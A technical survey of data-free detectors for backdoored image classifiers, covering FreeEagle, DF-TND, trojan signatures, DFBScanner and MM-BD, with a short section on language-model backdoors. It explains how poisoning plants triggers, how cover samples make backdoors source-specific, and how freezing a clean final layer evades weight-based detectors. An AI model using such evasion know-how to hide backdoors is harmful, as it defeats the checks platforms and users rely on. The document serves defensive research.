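# Detecting backdoored classifiers without data: FreeEagle, MM-BD, BARBIE and their results on complex triggers

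## Backdoors, their triggers, and a defender who has only the model

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A backdoor in a classifier has no visible effect on ordinary pictures, but when a picture carries a particular pattern or alteration, called the trigger, the network outputs a class the attacker chose beforehand, called the target class. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a street-sign classifier that classifies a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when the stop sign has a special sticker on it.

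The risk falls mostly on people who use networks they did not train. Hugging Face, Model Zoo and AWS Marketplace distribute models uploaded by third parties, and a platform that wants to screen an upload often has only the network's weights. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *FREEEAGLE* that uploaders often supply no clean validation data, meaning correctly labelled pictures for testing the model. For some tasks, the platform cannot collect substitutes either. Their example is a classifier that diagnoses a rare disease from images, because few such images exist and they are private.

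A validation set would not expose a backdoor by itself. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues planted backdoors in four recognition networks. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by at most 2.62 percentage points, while the networks assigned about 97% or more of the pictures with the trigger to the target class. Clean pictures matter because most detectors use them to search for a trigger. DF-TND, FreeEagle, MM-BD and BARBIE are for a defender who has no such pictures and must judge the network from its weights. Small fixed stickers are the easy case for detection, but the claims for FreeEagle, MM-BD and BARBIE extend to triggers that cover the whole image, depend on its content or change from one picture to the next.

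### How poisoning plants a backdoor

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights until its outputs match the labels of a large set of example pictures. An attacker who can tamper with that set adds the trigger to some of the pictures and changes their labels to the target class. Only the trigger reliably predicts the label in these altered pictures, so training produces weights that respond to it. The network learns its ordinary task from the other pictures, which have correct labels. Once the network is in use, the attacker adds the trigger to a new picture and obtains the target class.

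A few altered training images can be enough to plant a backdoor. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) tested this with about 600,000 face images of 1,283 people and an attacker who knew neither the network nor the rest of the data. Adding 57 images of faces with purple sunglasses pasted on gave an attack success rate (ASR) above 90%. The ASR is the share of triggered inputs that the network assigns to the target class.

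An attacker who uploads a finished model doesn't need to limit the number of poisoned images. Fu and colleagues assume the attacker controls the training data and all of the weights. In their own test models, one training image in five carries the trigger when the backdoor is meant to work on every class. Heavier poisoning may well leave a stronger trace in the weights, so a method that works on these models may not detect a backdoor made from a few dozen images.

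### Kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a patch, a small block of pixels that replaces part of the picture. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, write it as

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·u

where x is the clean picture, u the patch, and m a mask that equals 1 on the pixels the patch covers and 0 everywhere else. A white 4×4 square in the bottom right corner of a 32×32 picture of a traffic sign is a patch trigger; it covers 1.6% of the image. Triggers of any other form are complex triggers.

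An additive trigger adds the same small perturbation v to every picture, x′ = x + v, and clips the result to the range of valid pixel values. An attacker might, for instance, brighten every second column of a photograph of a ship by three levels out of 255, which nobody would notice. A blended trigger mixes a whole second image into the picture. In the formula of Chen and colleagues, with the notation that Fu's group uses,

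img_b = α·t + (1 − α)·img

where img is the clean picture, t the pattern and α the blend ratio. Chen's group blended a Hello Kitty cartoon into photographs of faces. At α = 0.2, a pixel of brightness 100 that lies under a pattern pixel of brightness 200 becomes 120, so the cartoon shows only as a faint ghost. A low ratio keeps the poisoned training images inconspicuous. After training, the attacker can raise the ratio, because a stronger blend sets off the backdoor more often.

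Patches, additive perturbations and blended images all apply one fixed operation to the pixels, whereas a filter trigger's effect on a pixel varies with the picture. One example is a photo filter that makes a picture look like a vintage photograph. For greyscale images of handwritten digits, Fu and colleagues use a colour negative instead. A natural trigger is something that can occur in an ordinary scene, so it needs no editing. In Fu and colleagues' example, the network labels a sheep in a green meadow "wolf" but labels other photographs of sheep correctly. A composite trigger combines the normal features of two classes in one picture. For example, half a photograph of a car beside half a photograph of a frog makes the network predict a third class, although a car or a frog alone does not.

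*WaNet* (2021) introduced a trigger that warps the whole image slightly and smoothly, a change that people tend to miss but networks detect easily. The same warp moves different pixels in different images, so the difference between the clean and warped versions varies from image to image. *WaNet* also describes networks that reached high attack accuracy by learning pixel-level artefacts of the warping instead of the warping itself. The trigger a network has learned can therefore differ from the one its attacker designed, and a detector that flags such a network may be responding to those artefacts instead of the warp.

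Sample-specific triggers differ most from the fixed sticker. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), a second neural network generates a different pattern for each picture. Besides clean and triggered pictures, the attacker's training data includes pictures x that carry the pattern generated for another picture x* and are labelled with the correct class of x. The backdoored network thus learns to ignore patterns generated for other pictures.

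### Which pictures the trigger works on

A trigger is source-agnostic (or class-agnostic) if it works on pictures of every class, and source-specific (or class-specific) if it works only on pictures of certain source classes. Ordinary poisoning tends to produce a source-agnostic trigger even when the attacker takes all the altered pictures from a single class. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, showed this on GTSRB, a set of German traffic-sign photographs with 43 classes. They altered 200 images of one class, 0.5% of the training set, and the network then classified 54.6% of pictures from all classes as the target when they carried the trigger. When the trigger was on random images that belonged to no class, the figure was 98.7%. The network had evidently learned to recognise the trigger independently of the sign underneath.

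To restrict the trigger to the source class, the attacker adds cover samples, which are images from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. The trigger alone then no longer predicts the target class, so the network has to learn the combination of trigger and source-class content. Tang and colleagues needed surprisingly few cover samples. With altered source-class images at 2% of the training data and cover samples at 0.1%, the backdoor sent 97.0% of triggered source-class images to the target class, and 12.1% of triggered images from other classes. When cover samples were raised to 1%, the second figure fell to 4.7% and the source-class rate rose slightly to 98.0%.

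An attacker has practical reasons to want a source-specific backdoor. A face-recognition system could misidentify one corrupt administrator as the chief executive and recognise everyone else correctly, even colleagues who display the same trigger. Someone else who discovers the trigger cannot use it. The sheep-in-the-meadow backdoor is also source-specific, at least as Fu's group describes it, because the meadow changes how the model classifies sheep.

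A clean-label attacker alters only pictures that already belong to the target class and leaves every label correct. In the methods above, the altered pictures have wrong labels, so a person who checks the training set could spot a stop sign labeled as a speed limit sign. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019) presents a clean-label attack. According to Wang, Xiang and colleagues, clean-label attackers weaken the features that normally identify the class, add features associated with the trigger, or do both, so that the network learns to rely on the trigger.

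### Reconstructing the trigger: Neural Cleanse

Many detectors of backdoors in finished networks try to reconstruct the trigger from the network's behaviour, and Neural Cleanse is the usual point of comparison. It assumes that a backdoor is a shortcut. Making a network classify every clean traffic sign as "speed limit" normally takes a large change to each picture, but if a 16-pixel sticker triggers the backdoor, changing about 16 pixels is enough.

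The defender picks a class t and a set of clean pictures, and uses gradient descent to find a mask m and a pattern Δ that minimise

loss(t, f(x′)) + λ·‖m‖₁, with x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

Here f(x′) is the network's output for the altered picture, and the loss shrinks as the altered pictures move into class t. ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels the pattern covers. The weight λ balances these two terms, and Wang, Yao and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the pattern still moves more than 99% of the clean pictures into class t. Repeating the search for each class gives one mask size per class.

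A backdoor's target class should have an unusually small mask. The defender computes an anomaly index for each mask by taking the distance between its size and the median size, then dividing it by 1.4826 times the median of these distances. If a small mask has an index above 2, the defender flags its class as a target. In the original tests, all six backdoored networks scored above 3 and their clean counterparts scored below 2. On GTSRB, the search recovered a trigger of size 14.71, compared with 16 pixels for the real one.

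This procedure requires a trigger that is small compared with the changes that move pictures between ordinary classes, that one mask and one pattern can reproduce on every picture, and that works on pictures of every class. Wang, Yao and colleagues measured the size limit on GTSRB, where the anomaly index dropped below the threshold once the white square grew beyond 14×14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. Blended triggers seem likely to exceed this limit too. With every mask value set to 0.2, Neural Cleanse's formula becomes the blending formula, and on a 32×32 picture such a mask has a size of about 205, slightly more than that of a 14×14 square. The search can still succeed if some much smaller pattern sets off the same backdoor. Wang and Yao's group saw this with a square of size 3,481, for which the search found a working substitute of size 311.

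Filter, warped, natural and composite triggers have no fixed mask and pattern to recover, and cross-trigger training makes it less likely that many pictures could share one pattern. Wang, Xiang and colleagues point out more generally that a reconstruction method's equations must assume a particular way of embedding the trigger, so the method may miss a backdoor that uses another.

A detector's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of backdoored models it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean models it flags. Both matter to a platform because backdoored uploads are presumably rare. If 10 of 1,000 uploaded models have a backdoor, a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% flags 9 of them, along with about 50 clean models.

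Fu's group and Zhang, Bai and colleagues, in *BARBIE* (2025), both ran Neural Cleanse as a baseline, and they tested three of the same combinations of dataset and network type. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and MNIST contains handwritten digits. The table gives the true positive rate (TPR) for source-agnostic triggers.

| Dataset and network | Tested by | Patch | Blended | Filter |
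|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, GoogLeNet | Fu and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 51% |
| GTSRB, GoogLeNet | Zhang and colleagues | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Fu and colleagues | 90% | 70% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Zhang and colleagues | 8% | 18% | 16% |
| MNIST, CNN-7 | Fu and colleagues | 83% | 90% | 32% |
| MNIST, CNN-7 | Zhang and colleagues | 21% | 55% | 10% |

Fu and colleagues' results are what one would expect from the equations of Neural Cleanse. It does well on patches, reasonably well on blended images, and much worse on filters, and it found none of their natural or composite backdoors. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, however, it fails even on the patch, the trigger it was made for. Both groups used 30% of their models to choose a threshold that kept the FPR at about 5%, so the threshold rule can hardly explain a gap between 100% and 0%. The cause is more likely to be how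 they trained the backdoored models or ran the search. This also makes Zhang's test of sample-specific triggers less informative. When all triggers shared one target class, Neural Cleanse caught 28% of the models on MNIST and none on the other three datasets, but since it had missed nearly all the patches, it would probably have missed these triggers whatever their form.

The evidence on source-specific triggers is firmer, because independent groups agree. In Fu's tests, the TPR on them never exceeded 33%. Tang and colleagues trained 1,376 GTSRB networks with source-specific backdoors, and Neural Cleanse flagged the true target class in 89 of them, or 6.5%. It also flagged 3,096 of 57,792 innocent classes, or 5.4%, so a target class was barely more likely to be flagged than any other. Neural Cleanse misses these backdoors because it looks for a pattern that causes misclassification in images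 from all classes, while the planted trigger works on images from only one.

Wang, Yao and colleagues had foreseen the problem and proposed running the search separately for each pair of source and target classes. This worked on the one pair they tried, from MNIST. It multiplies the computation by the number of classes, and they left reducing that computation to future work. It also needs clean images of each source class, which the platform with the rare-disease classifier does not have.

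### Looking inside the network instead

A detector can split a classifier in two at a chosen layer, called the separation layer. The first part, the feature extractor, turns a picture into a long list of numbers, the activations at that layer, which form the picture's latent representation. The second part, the classifier part, turns the latent representation into one score per class, called a logit. A last step, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The margin of a class is its logit minus the highest logit of any other class. If a picture gets logits of 9 for "stop", 4 for "speed limit" and 1 for "yield", the margin of "stop" is 5 and that of "speed limit" is −5.

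A defender who does not know what the trigger looks like can look for its effect inside the network. A sticker, a photo filter and a warp change an image's pixels in different ways, but each has to push the target class's logit above all the others to change the classifier's answer. Fu and colleagues argue similarly that the feature extractor turns any trigger into a change in some of the numbers in the latent representation, and that a defender can study how the rest of the network treats those numbers without knowing what produced them.

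Many defences also assume latent separability, meaning that triggered and clean inputs produce distinguishable latent representations. The assumption is plausible for source-agnostic triggers. Tang and colleagues took all the pictures that a backdoored network assigned to the target class and plotted their latent representations along the two main directions of variation. Pictures that belonged to that class formed one cluster, and pictures with the trigger formed another. After the researchers added cover samples to the training set, the two clusters merged.

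The plot does not prove that the difference had disappeared, because it shows only two of the hundreds or thousands of dimensions in a latent representation. Tang's group also built a detector, SCAn, that compares the spread of representations across all classes, and they report that it finds source-specific backdoors that simple clustering misses. But SCAn needs both clean pictures and the pictures under suspicion, so a defender who has only the weights cannot use it. Other attackers have since trained networks specifically to make triggered and clean representations alike.

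### What "data-free" leaves out

A defender may lack clean inputs, triggered inputs or reference models, and detectors differ in which of these they need. Clean inputs are correctly labelled pictures with no trigger; Neural Cleanse needs them to start its search. Triggered inputs are pictures that carry the attacker's trigger. STRIP lays each incoming picture over several others and checks whether the network's answer stays suspiciously stable. It can reveal a backdoor only when a triggered picture arrives, and by then the network is already in use. Reference models are other networks that the defender knows or assumes to be clean, or knows to be backdoored. The defender uses them to learn what values a detector's score normally takes and to set the threshold.

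A "data-free" detector uses neither clean nor triggered inputs, but it may use reference models. Zhang and colleagues give their defender no data, yet BARBIE takes the normal range of its scores from a few networks known to be clean. They expect a platform to get these networks from trusted third parties or from its own stock. Wang, Xiang and colleagues assume that no clean classifier for the same task is available, because a defender who had one could use it in place of the suspicious model. That objection applies less to a platform, which has to judge other people's uploads whether or not it owns a good model. But a platform that cannot obtain images of a rare disease cannot train a clean classifier on them either, so a detector becomes harder to use the more such classifiers it needs to set its threshold.

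## DF-TND and detectors that inspect the weights

Neural Cleanse uses clean pictures only as starting points for its search, so a defender who has none can try starting from something else. In *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) start from random noise with their data-free TrojanNet detector (DF-TND). DF-TND still reconstructs an input picture, while other detectors instead look for traces of the backdoor in the weights of the network's last layer.

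### How DF-TND searches from noise

Like Neural Cleanse, DF-TND is based on the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut to the target class. If a trigger sends every picture to that class, some neurons near the end of the network must respond to it very strongly, whatever else the picture shows. DF-TND searches for an input that activates such neurons as strongly as possible, then checks which class's score rises.

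The defender generates N noise images. For each noise image x, a gradient-based search looks for a mask m and a pattern δ that maximise

w₁·r₁(x′) + … + w_d·r_d(x′) − λ·‖m‖₁

Here x′ is the noise image with the pattern laid over it through the mask, and r₁ to r_d are the activations of the d neurons just before the final classification layers. The weights w₁ to w_d are non-negative and add up to 1. The search adjusts them along with the mask and the pattern, so the defender does not have to guess which neurons belong to the backdoor. The mask and the penalty λ work as in Neural Cleanse.

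Nothing in this formula names a class. Where Neural Cleanse searches class by class, DF-TND runs one search per noise image and looks at the classes only afterwards. For each class k it computes the average rise in the logit f_k:

L_k = (1/N) · Σᵢ [f_k(x′ᵢ) − f_k(xᵢ)]

If L_k reaches a threshold T, the defender flags the network and takes k as the target class. In one backdoored network, the search raised the target class's logit by about 600, while in a clean network it raised no logit by more than 10. With any threshold between 55 and 400, the detector caught more than 85% of the backdoored networks that Wang and Zhang's group tested and passed more than 90% of the clean ones. But logits have no fixed scale, so a threshold that suits these networks may not suit others, and the defender needs reference models to find out.

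Wang, Zhang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.99 for DF-TND on ten backdoored and ten clean networks, using 1,000 starting images per network. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. Twenty networks are a small sample, and these attackers had poisoned 10% of the training data. When they poisoned 1%, the attack success rate was 82% and the AUC was 0.94. At 0.5%, these fell to 30% and 0.70. The backdoors that are hardest to detect with DF-TND can therefore still be dangerous, since a car might misread a stop sign three times in ten.

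### Source-specific backdoors and the failure on patches

DF-TND computes a separate mask and pattern for each noise image. Fu and colleagues nevertheless attribute its failure on source-specific backdoors to its reliance on a universal perturbation, a single change that makes the network misclassify any input. That description fits Neural Cleanse better. Wang and Zhang's group do compute a universal perturbation, but for a companion detector, DL-TND, which needs at least one clean image per class.

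DF-TND assumes that the trigger raises the target class's logit on any background, even noise. A source-specific backdoor violates this assumption because its cover samples train the network to respond to the trigger only when features of the source class are also present, and a noise image has no such features. Even if the search found the exact trigger, the target's logit might hardly move. To activate the backdoor, the search would also have to add source-class features to the noise, which the penalty on large masks discourages.

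Fu's group ran the published DF-TND code with default settings on networks with patch triggers. The table gives DF-TND's TPR at an FPR of at most 5%. ImageNet-R is their selection of 20 classes from ImageNet.

| Network | Layers | Dataset | TPR, source-agnostic patch | TPR, source-specific patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 50 | ImageNet-R | 76% | 18% |
| GoogLeNet | 22 | GTSRB | 23% | 19% |
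| VGG-16 | 16 | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0% |
| CNN-7 | 7 | MNIST | 5% | 4% |

The source-specific version lowers DF-TND's detection rate substantially only on ResNet-50, because the rate was already low on the other three networks. Flagging networks at random would catch about 5% of the backdoored ones at this false positive rate, so on VGG-16 and CNN-7 DF-TND did no better than chance against the simplest kind of trigger. It also missed most complex triggers in the same tests.

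Fu and colleagues suggest that DF-TND works better on deeper networks. It has to rebuild an input picture from activations deep in the network, and they think that feature extractors with more layers yield better reconstructions. They base this on the gap between the results on ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet. The result on VGG-16 also fits, but each network was trained on a different dataset. ResNet-50 classified photographs of 224×224 pixels into 20 classes, while VGG-16 classified 32×32 pictures into 10, so the effect of depth cannot be separated from that of picture size or the number of classes. Small pictures alone do not defeat the search, because in the 2020 experiments DF-TND recovered recognisable triggers from ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Running DF-TND on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with the same data would be a better test of the explanation.

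### Trojan signatures in the final layer

A detector that reconstructs no picture avoids this difficulty. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) describes one that inspects only the final layer. This layer holds a list of weights W_i for each class i and computes the class's logit by multiplying W_i with the layer's input, the latent representation z. In most image classifiers, z has just passed through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so z contains no negative numbers.

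Their argument follows the weights through training. After the network has processed a picture, training changes the weights of class i by

W_i ← W_i + η·(y_i − p_i)·z

where η is a small step size, p_i is the probability the network gave to class i, and y_i is 1 if i is the picture's label and 0 if it is not. The factor y_i − p_i is positive only for the labelled class. Each picture therefore raises the weights of its own class and lowers those of the others.

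Suppose a stop sign with the trigger is labeled "speed limit", the network gives that label a probability of 0.1, and z is (2, 0, 1). The weights of "speed limit" then change by 0.9·η·(2, 0, 1), so none of them decreases. A non-target class gets such increases only from its own pictures, while the target class also gets them from altered pictures of every other class, so its average weight should end up unusually high.

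To decide whether the highest average is unusual, the detector uses Dixon's Q test, a standard test for a single outlier in a small sample:

Q = (largest average − second largest average) / (largest average − smallest average)

If the average weights of seven classes range from −0.010 to 0 and the eighth class has an average of 0.015, then Q is 0.015/0.025 = 0.6. The published threshold for an outlier among eight classes is 0.468 at 90% confidence, so the defender would flag the eighth class as a target. Used this way, the method needs neither images nor reference models.

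Fields and colleagues tested the method on 174 backdoored and 502 clean networks from TrojAI, a research programme that published large sets of such models. With a threshold of 0.38, it caught 98% of the networks with a patch trigger (a coloured polygon) at an FPR of 3.8%. They also trained GTSRB networks with two different target classes, one with 210 training pictures and one with 2,250. The target class stood out in both cases, so an outlying average does not merely reflect a class having more pictures than the rest.

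The paper reports two incompatible results for networks triggered by an Instagram filter. The text gives a TPR of 98% at an FPR of 9%, but a table of the same results gives a TPR of 83.7% at that FPR. According to the table, catching about 95% of the filter backdoors would mean flagging 44.6% of the clean networks. The lower TPR is safer to rely on, particularly because the paper also reports that more of the filter networks have low Q values.

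The thresholds in these results come from the benchmark, not from the published tables. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) supports this choice by noting that the final-layer weights of clean networks also vary, by an amount that depends on the architecture and the dataset. A large collection of clean and backdoored networks gives a better threshold. The test can run without reference models, but they matter a good deal for its accuracy.

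Fields's group derive their method for a trigger that works on every class, although they describe it as free of assumptions about the trigger. If the attacker relabels pictures from only one source class, only that class adds to the target class's weights, and the cover samples lower them. A clean-label attacker relabels nothing, so no other class adds to the target's weights. The trace is also weaker when the attacker poisons less data. In the TrojAI networks, Q rose with the share of poisoned training data, with a correlation of 0.27 for polygons and 0.51 for filters.

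The test can also miss patches. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to networks with eight different patch designs. On CIFAR-10, the test flagged all 32 backdoored GoogLeNets and none of the 32 backdoored PreactResNet-18s. On GTSRB, it flagged all 40 backdoored GoogLeNets and again no PreactResNet-18s. The ReLU assumption may be involved, because if the numbers in z can be negative, adding up features from every class does not necessarily raise the average weight.

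### Combining many measurements: DFBScanner

The missed networks led Yu and colleagues to ask what else a backdoor changes in the final layer. That layer usually adds a fixed number to each logit, the bias b_i. If the trigger shifts the latent representation of a picture from z to z + d, the target class t beats another class j by

(W_t − W_j)·z + (W_t − W_j)·d + (b_t − b_j)

The first term comes from the ordinary content of the picture and usually favours the correct class, so the other two have to outweigh it. Training can achieve this by aligning W_t with the shift d, raising the target's bias, or both. In a ResNet-18 with a blended trigger, the target had the largest bias of any class, but its weights were not clearly raised. In two PreactResNet-18 networks, the target's weights had an unusually long tail of low values, which pulled the distribution down. A detector that looks only for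 an unusually high average weight can miss all three networks.

Their detector, DFBScanner, therefore computes 62 indicators for each class. Twelve are basic quantities, including the mean and variance of the weights, the length of the weight vector, the bias, and the angle between the class's weight vector and those of the other classes. Another 48 express each basic quantity relative to the other classes in four ways, for instance as a number of standard deviations from the mean. The last two are further combinations of weights and biases. DFBScanner averages a selection of the indicators to give each class one score.

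DFBScanner compares a network's whole list of scores with the average list from clean networks, rather than checking directly whether one score is too high. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional and falls as their proportions diverge. Suppose clean networks for a three-class task average (0.4, 0.5, 0.4). A network with scores (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) has a similarity of 0.99, and one with (0.4, 0.5, 0.9) has 0.92. If the similarity is below a threshold, DFBScanner flags the network and names the class with the highest score as the target.

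The whole procedure takes about a millisecond on a CPU, compared with 13 to 106 seconds on a GPU for DF-TND in Fu's tests. It needs no images, real or synthetic. But to choose the indicators and the threshold, Yu's group trained 160 clean and 864 backdoored reference models, using the same attacks that they later tested. The TPR of 97% at an FPR of 1% over a range of triggers depends on these reference models. The reference set does not have to include every attack, since in a test on a larger set of networks, leaving out a random half of the attacks lowered the TPR on CIFAR-10 only from 90.2% to 88.2%.

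The clean networks must also have the same list of classes as the suspect, because the comparison runs class by class. This requirement is harder to meet, and such networks cannot be obtained for the rare-disease classifier. Yu and colleagues also tried a version without a preset threshold or a clean average. It compares all the networks in a pool with one another and flags those least like the rest. Among 126 clean and 18 backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, it flagged 17 of the backdoored networks and none of the clean ones. A platform can do this for a popular task with many uploads, most of them clean, but not for a model that is the only one of its kind.

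DFBScanner should miss backdoors that leave the final layer unchanged, and an attacker who trains the whole model can create them. Yu's group trained clean networks, froze their final layers and then trained the remaining layers on poisoned data. DFBScanner caught 11.7% of the resulting backdoors on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on GTSRB. The method lowered attack success by about 8 or 9 percentage points and accuracy on clean inputs by between 2 and 3 points, which seems a small loss for a backdoor that is rarely detected. It should also defeat trojan signatures, since the weights they examine come from a clean network.

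Even without such an attacker, the trace can spread over several layers. On CIFAR-10, the TPR fell to 80% for VGG-16 and 66% for a small network with six convolutional layers. Yu's group attributed these drops to both networks ending in more than one fully connected layer, which dilutes the anomaly. They did not test source-specific backdoors with cover samples. Such backdoors may well leave a weaker trace in the final layer too, because they draw altered images from only a few classes.

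### Methods that need pictures or many known models

Two other methods appear alongside these but require more than these do. *Randomized Channel Shuffling* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) is meant for people who collect training pictures from the open web or outside suppliers and cannot check them all. It looks for backdoored classes by randomly shuffling channels, the parallel outputs of a layer. Its subtitle describes detection "without clean datasets", which is a weaker condition than having no data, because these users still hold pictures, though untrustworthy ones. Yu and colleagues list the method separately from the data-free detectors, and it probably doesn't suit a platform that holds only the weights.

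Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, train a classifier to tell clean from poisoned networks by their weights, after aligning the networks with one another and subtracting the weights of a reference model. The method needs no images, but it does need a large number of labelled networks to learn from. It performed well on many benchmarks, which supply those networks. A platform would have to assemble its own collection for the kinds of model it receives.

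### Language models

DF-TND, trojan signatures and DFBScanner all compute a number for each class, so they need a fixed list of classes that is short enough to compare and includes the attacker's target. An outlier test also needs more than two classes. With two, the gap between the largest and second largest average weight is the whole range, so Q equals 1 for every network, clean or backdoored. A language model that writes text picks each next token, a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and the attacker may want a whole passage, such as insecure code, that corresponds to no single token. Detectors for language models therefore work differently and need other material. CLIBE (2025), made mainly for text classifiers, searches for a small change to the model's weights that moves a few sample texts into a chosen class. It then measures how well the same change works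 on other texts, because the change carries over more readily in a backdoored model. It needs sample texts but not the trigger. PEFTGuard (2025) examines models adapted by training a small set of extra weights and, as Yu and colleagues describe it, requires a collection of clean and backdoored models on which to train a detector.

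## FreeEagle: looking for a class that the classifier part favours

A detector that examines only the final layer can miss a backdoor whose trace is spread over several layers. FreeEagle examines much more of the network. It cuts the network near the middle, feeds the classifier part an artificial latent representation for each class, and checks whether the outputs favour one class. Fu and colleagues presented it at USENIX Security 2023 as the first data-free detector that works on complex backdoors, including source-specific ones.

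### Why a backdoor should leave a bias

Suppose an attacker's trigger makes the network classify cats as grey wolves. The latent representation of a triggered cat photograph contains both the trigger's features and the features the network normally uses to identify a cat. For the attack to work, the classifier part has to give the trigger's features priority over the cat's.

Fu and colleagues argue that training does this by strengthening the influence of the trigger's features and weakening that of the cat's. Even a cat without the trigger then gets a slightly higher probability of being a grey wolf. In an illustration from their conference slides, a clean cat gets a probability of 0.85 for "cat" and 0.12 for "grey wolf". A hamster, which is not a source class in this example, gets 1.00 for "hamster". In real networks the bias can be much smaller. For example, the target class might get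 0.01 while another wrong class gets 0.00001.

A network could in principle give the trigger's features a very large weight and change nothing else, so that the cat's features keep their influence. The update rule for final-layer weights, W_i ← W_i + η·(y_i − p_i)·z, suggests why this is unlikely. Suppose one latent dimension responds to cats and another to the trigger, so that a clean cat has z = (2, 0) and a triggered cat, labelled "grey wolf", has z = (2, 1). If the network gives that label a probability of 0.1, the weights of "grey wolf" change by 0.9·η·(2, 1), so the weight on the cat dimension grows twice as fast as the weight on the trigger dimension. Training on clean cats reduces the cat weight again, but only in proportion to the probability of "grey wolf" that they still receive. This reduction shrinks as the probability approaches zero, so part of the increase may well remain.

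Cover samples should not remove this bias. Hamster images with the trigger and the correct label lower the "grey wolf" weights on the trigger and on hamster features, but do not change the weight on the cat dimension. FreeEagle may therefore be able to detect source-specific backdoors, most of which DF-TND missed.

Even a defender with clean pictures might not see the bias, because differences in picture quality also change the classifier's outputs and hide the backdoor's effect. In the slides, a good picture of a cat gets 0.97 for "cat" and 0.00 for "grey wolf", while a poor one gets 0.65 for "cat", 0.24 for "hamster" and 0.05 for "grey wolf". FreeEagle avoids this variation by computing a representation of each class from the weights alone.

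### From the weights to a table of probabilities

The defender first chooses the separation layer, which becomes the first layer of the classifier part. Fu and colleagues recommend a layer near the middle for networks of up to 30 layers and one around the 10th for deeper networks. They cut VGG-16 at the 8th layer, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 at the 10th, and CNN-7 at the 5th. If the cut is too close to the input, the feature extractor may be too short to turn the trigger into distinct features. If it is too close to the output, the attacker can hide the backdoor in the layers before it, much as attackers evaded DFBScanner by freezing a clean final layer. Even without such an attacker, moving the cut in VGG-16 from the 8th to the 11th layer lowered the TPR on CIFAR-10 from 88% to 83% for a mixture of triggers.

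For each class c, FreeEagle then searches for a dummy representation z_c, a list of numbers that the classifier part assigns to class c with high confidence. It starts from random numbers, keeps the network's weights fixed, and uses gradient descent to minimise

CE(g(z_c), c) + 0.005·‖z_c‖₂

Here g is the classifier part including the softmax, so g(z_c) is a list of class probabilities. CE is the cross-entropy, which equals minus the logarithm of the probability of class c and falls to zero as that probability approaches 1. The last term penalises the length of z_c, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

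Without the penalty, the search could keep enlarging the numbers, because the probability of class c can always move closer to 1. The probabilities of the other classes would shrink towards zero, and so would the bias. For a representation of length 10, the penalty adds 0.05 to the total, about as much as giving class c a probability of 95% instead of 100%. The search therefore tends to stop while the other classes still have small probabilities that the defender can compare.

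If the separation layer follows a ReLU, real latent representations contain no negative numbers, so FreeEagle sets any negative number in z_c to zero after each step. It runs the search twice for each class and averages the results, which makes the dummy depend less on its random start.

Fu and colleagues also say that the search space is much smaller at an inner layer than for a whole picture, but an inner layer does not always have fewer numbers to search. In a standard VGG-16 applied to 32×32 colour pictures, the 8th layer receives 4,096 numbers, while the picture has 3,072. The practical advantage is that the search does not have to run back through the first seven layers.

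FreeEagle next passes each averaged dummy through the classifier part and records the output probabilities in a table with one row per dummy and one column per output class. For example, the entry in the "cat" row and the "grey wolf" column is the probability of "grey wolf" for the cat dummy. Each dummy gets a high probability for its own class by construction, so FreeEagle sets the diagonal of the table to zero. It then averages each column to get a list v, which measures how much probability the classifier part gives each class on the dummies of the other classes.

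FreeEagle searches only for representations of the ordinary classes, not for the trigger or its features in the latent representation. This search works against the signal, because raising the probability of "cat" lowers that of every other class, including "grey wolf". The bias appears in the table only if the search cannot easily find cat features without it.

In Fu and colleagues' tables, a source-agnostic backdoor with target class 8 appears as a bright column, while a source-specific backdoor from class 9 to class 14 appears as a single bright cell. FreeEagle computes a value for every pair of source and target classes, but its score uses only the column averages, which makes the single cell harder to detect. In a ten-class network, one entry of 0.12 raises the target's average by 0.012, while nine such entries raise it by 0.108.

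### Scoring the column averages

The score measures how far the largest column average stands above the others:

M = (max(v) − Q3) / (Q3 − Q1)

Q1 and Q3 are the first and third quartiles of v. One common way to find them is to sort the averages, split them into a lower and an upper half, and take the median of each half. With ten classes, this makes Q1 the third smallest average and Q3 the third largest. Dividing by Q3 − Q1 adjusts for how much the averages normally differ, so multiplying all the averages by the same factor leaves M unchanged.

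Suppose the ten averages, in thousandths, are (1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 20). Q1 is 2 and Q3 is 5, so M = (20 − 5)/(5 − 2) = 5. The class with the average of 20 receives far more probability from the other classes' dummies than any other class does, as one would expect of a backdoor's target. If the largest average is 8 instead of 20, then M = (8 − 5)/(5 − 2) = 1, which is typical of a clean network trained on colour pictures.

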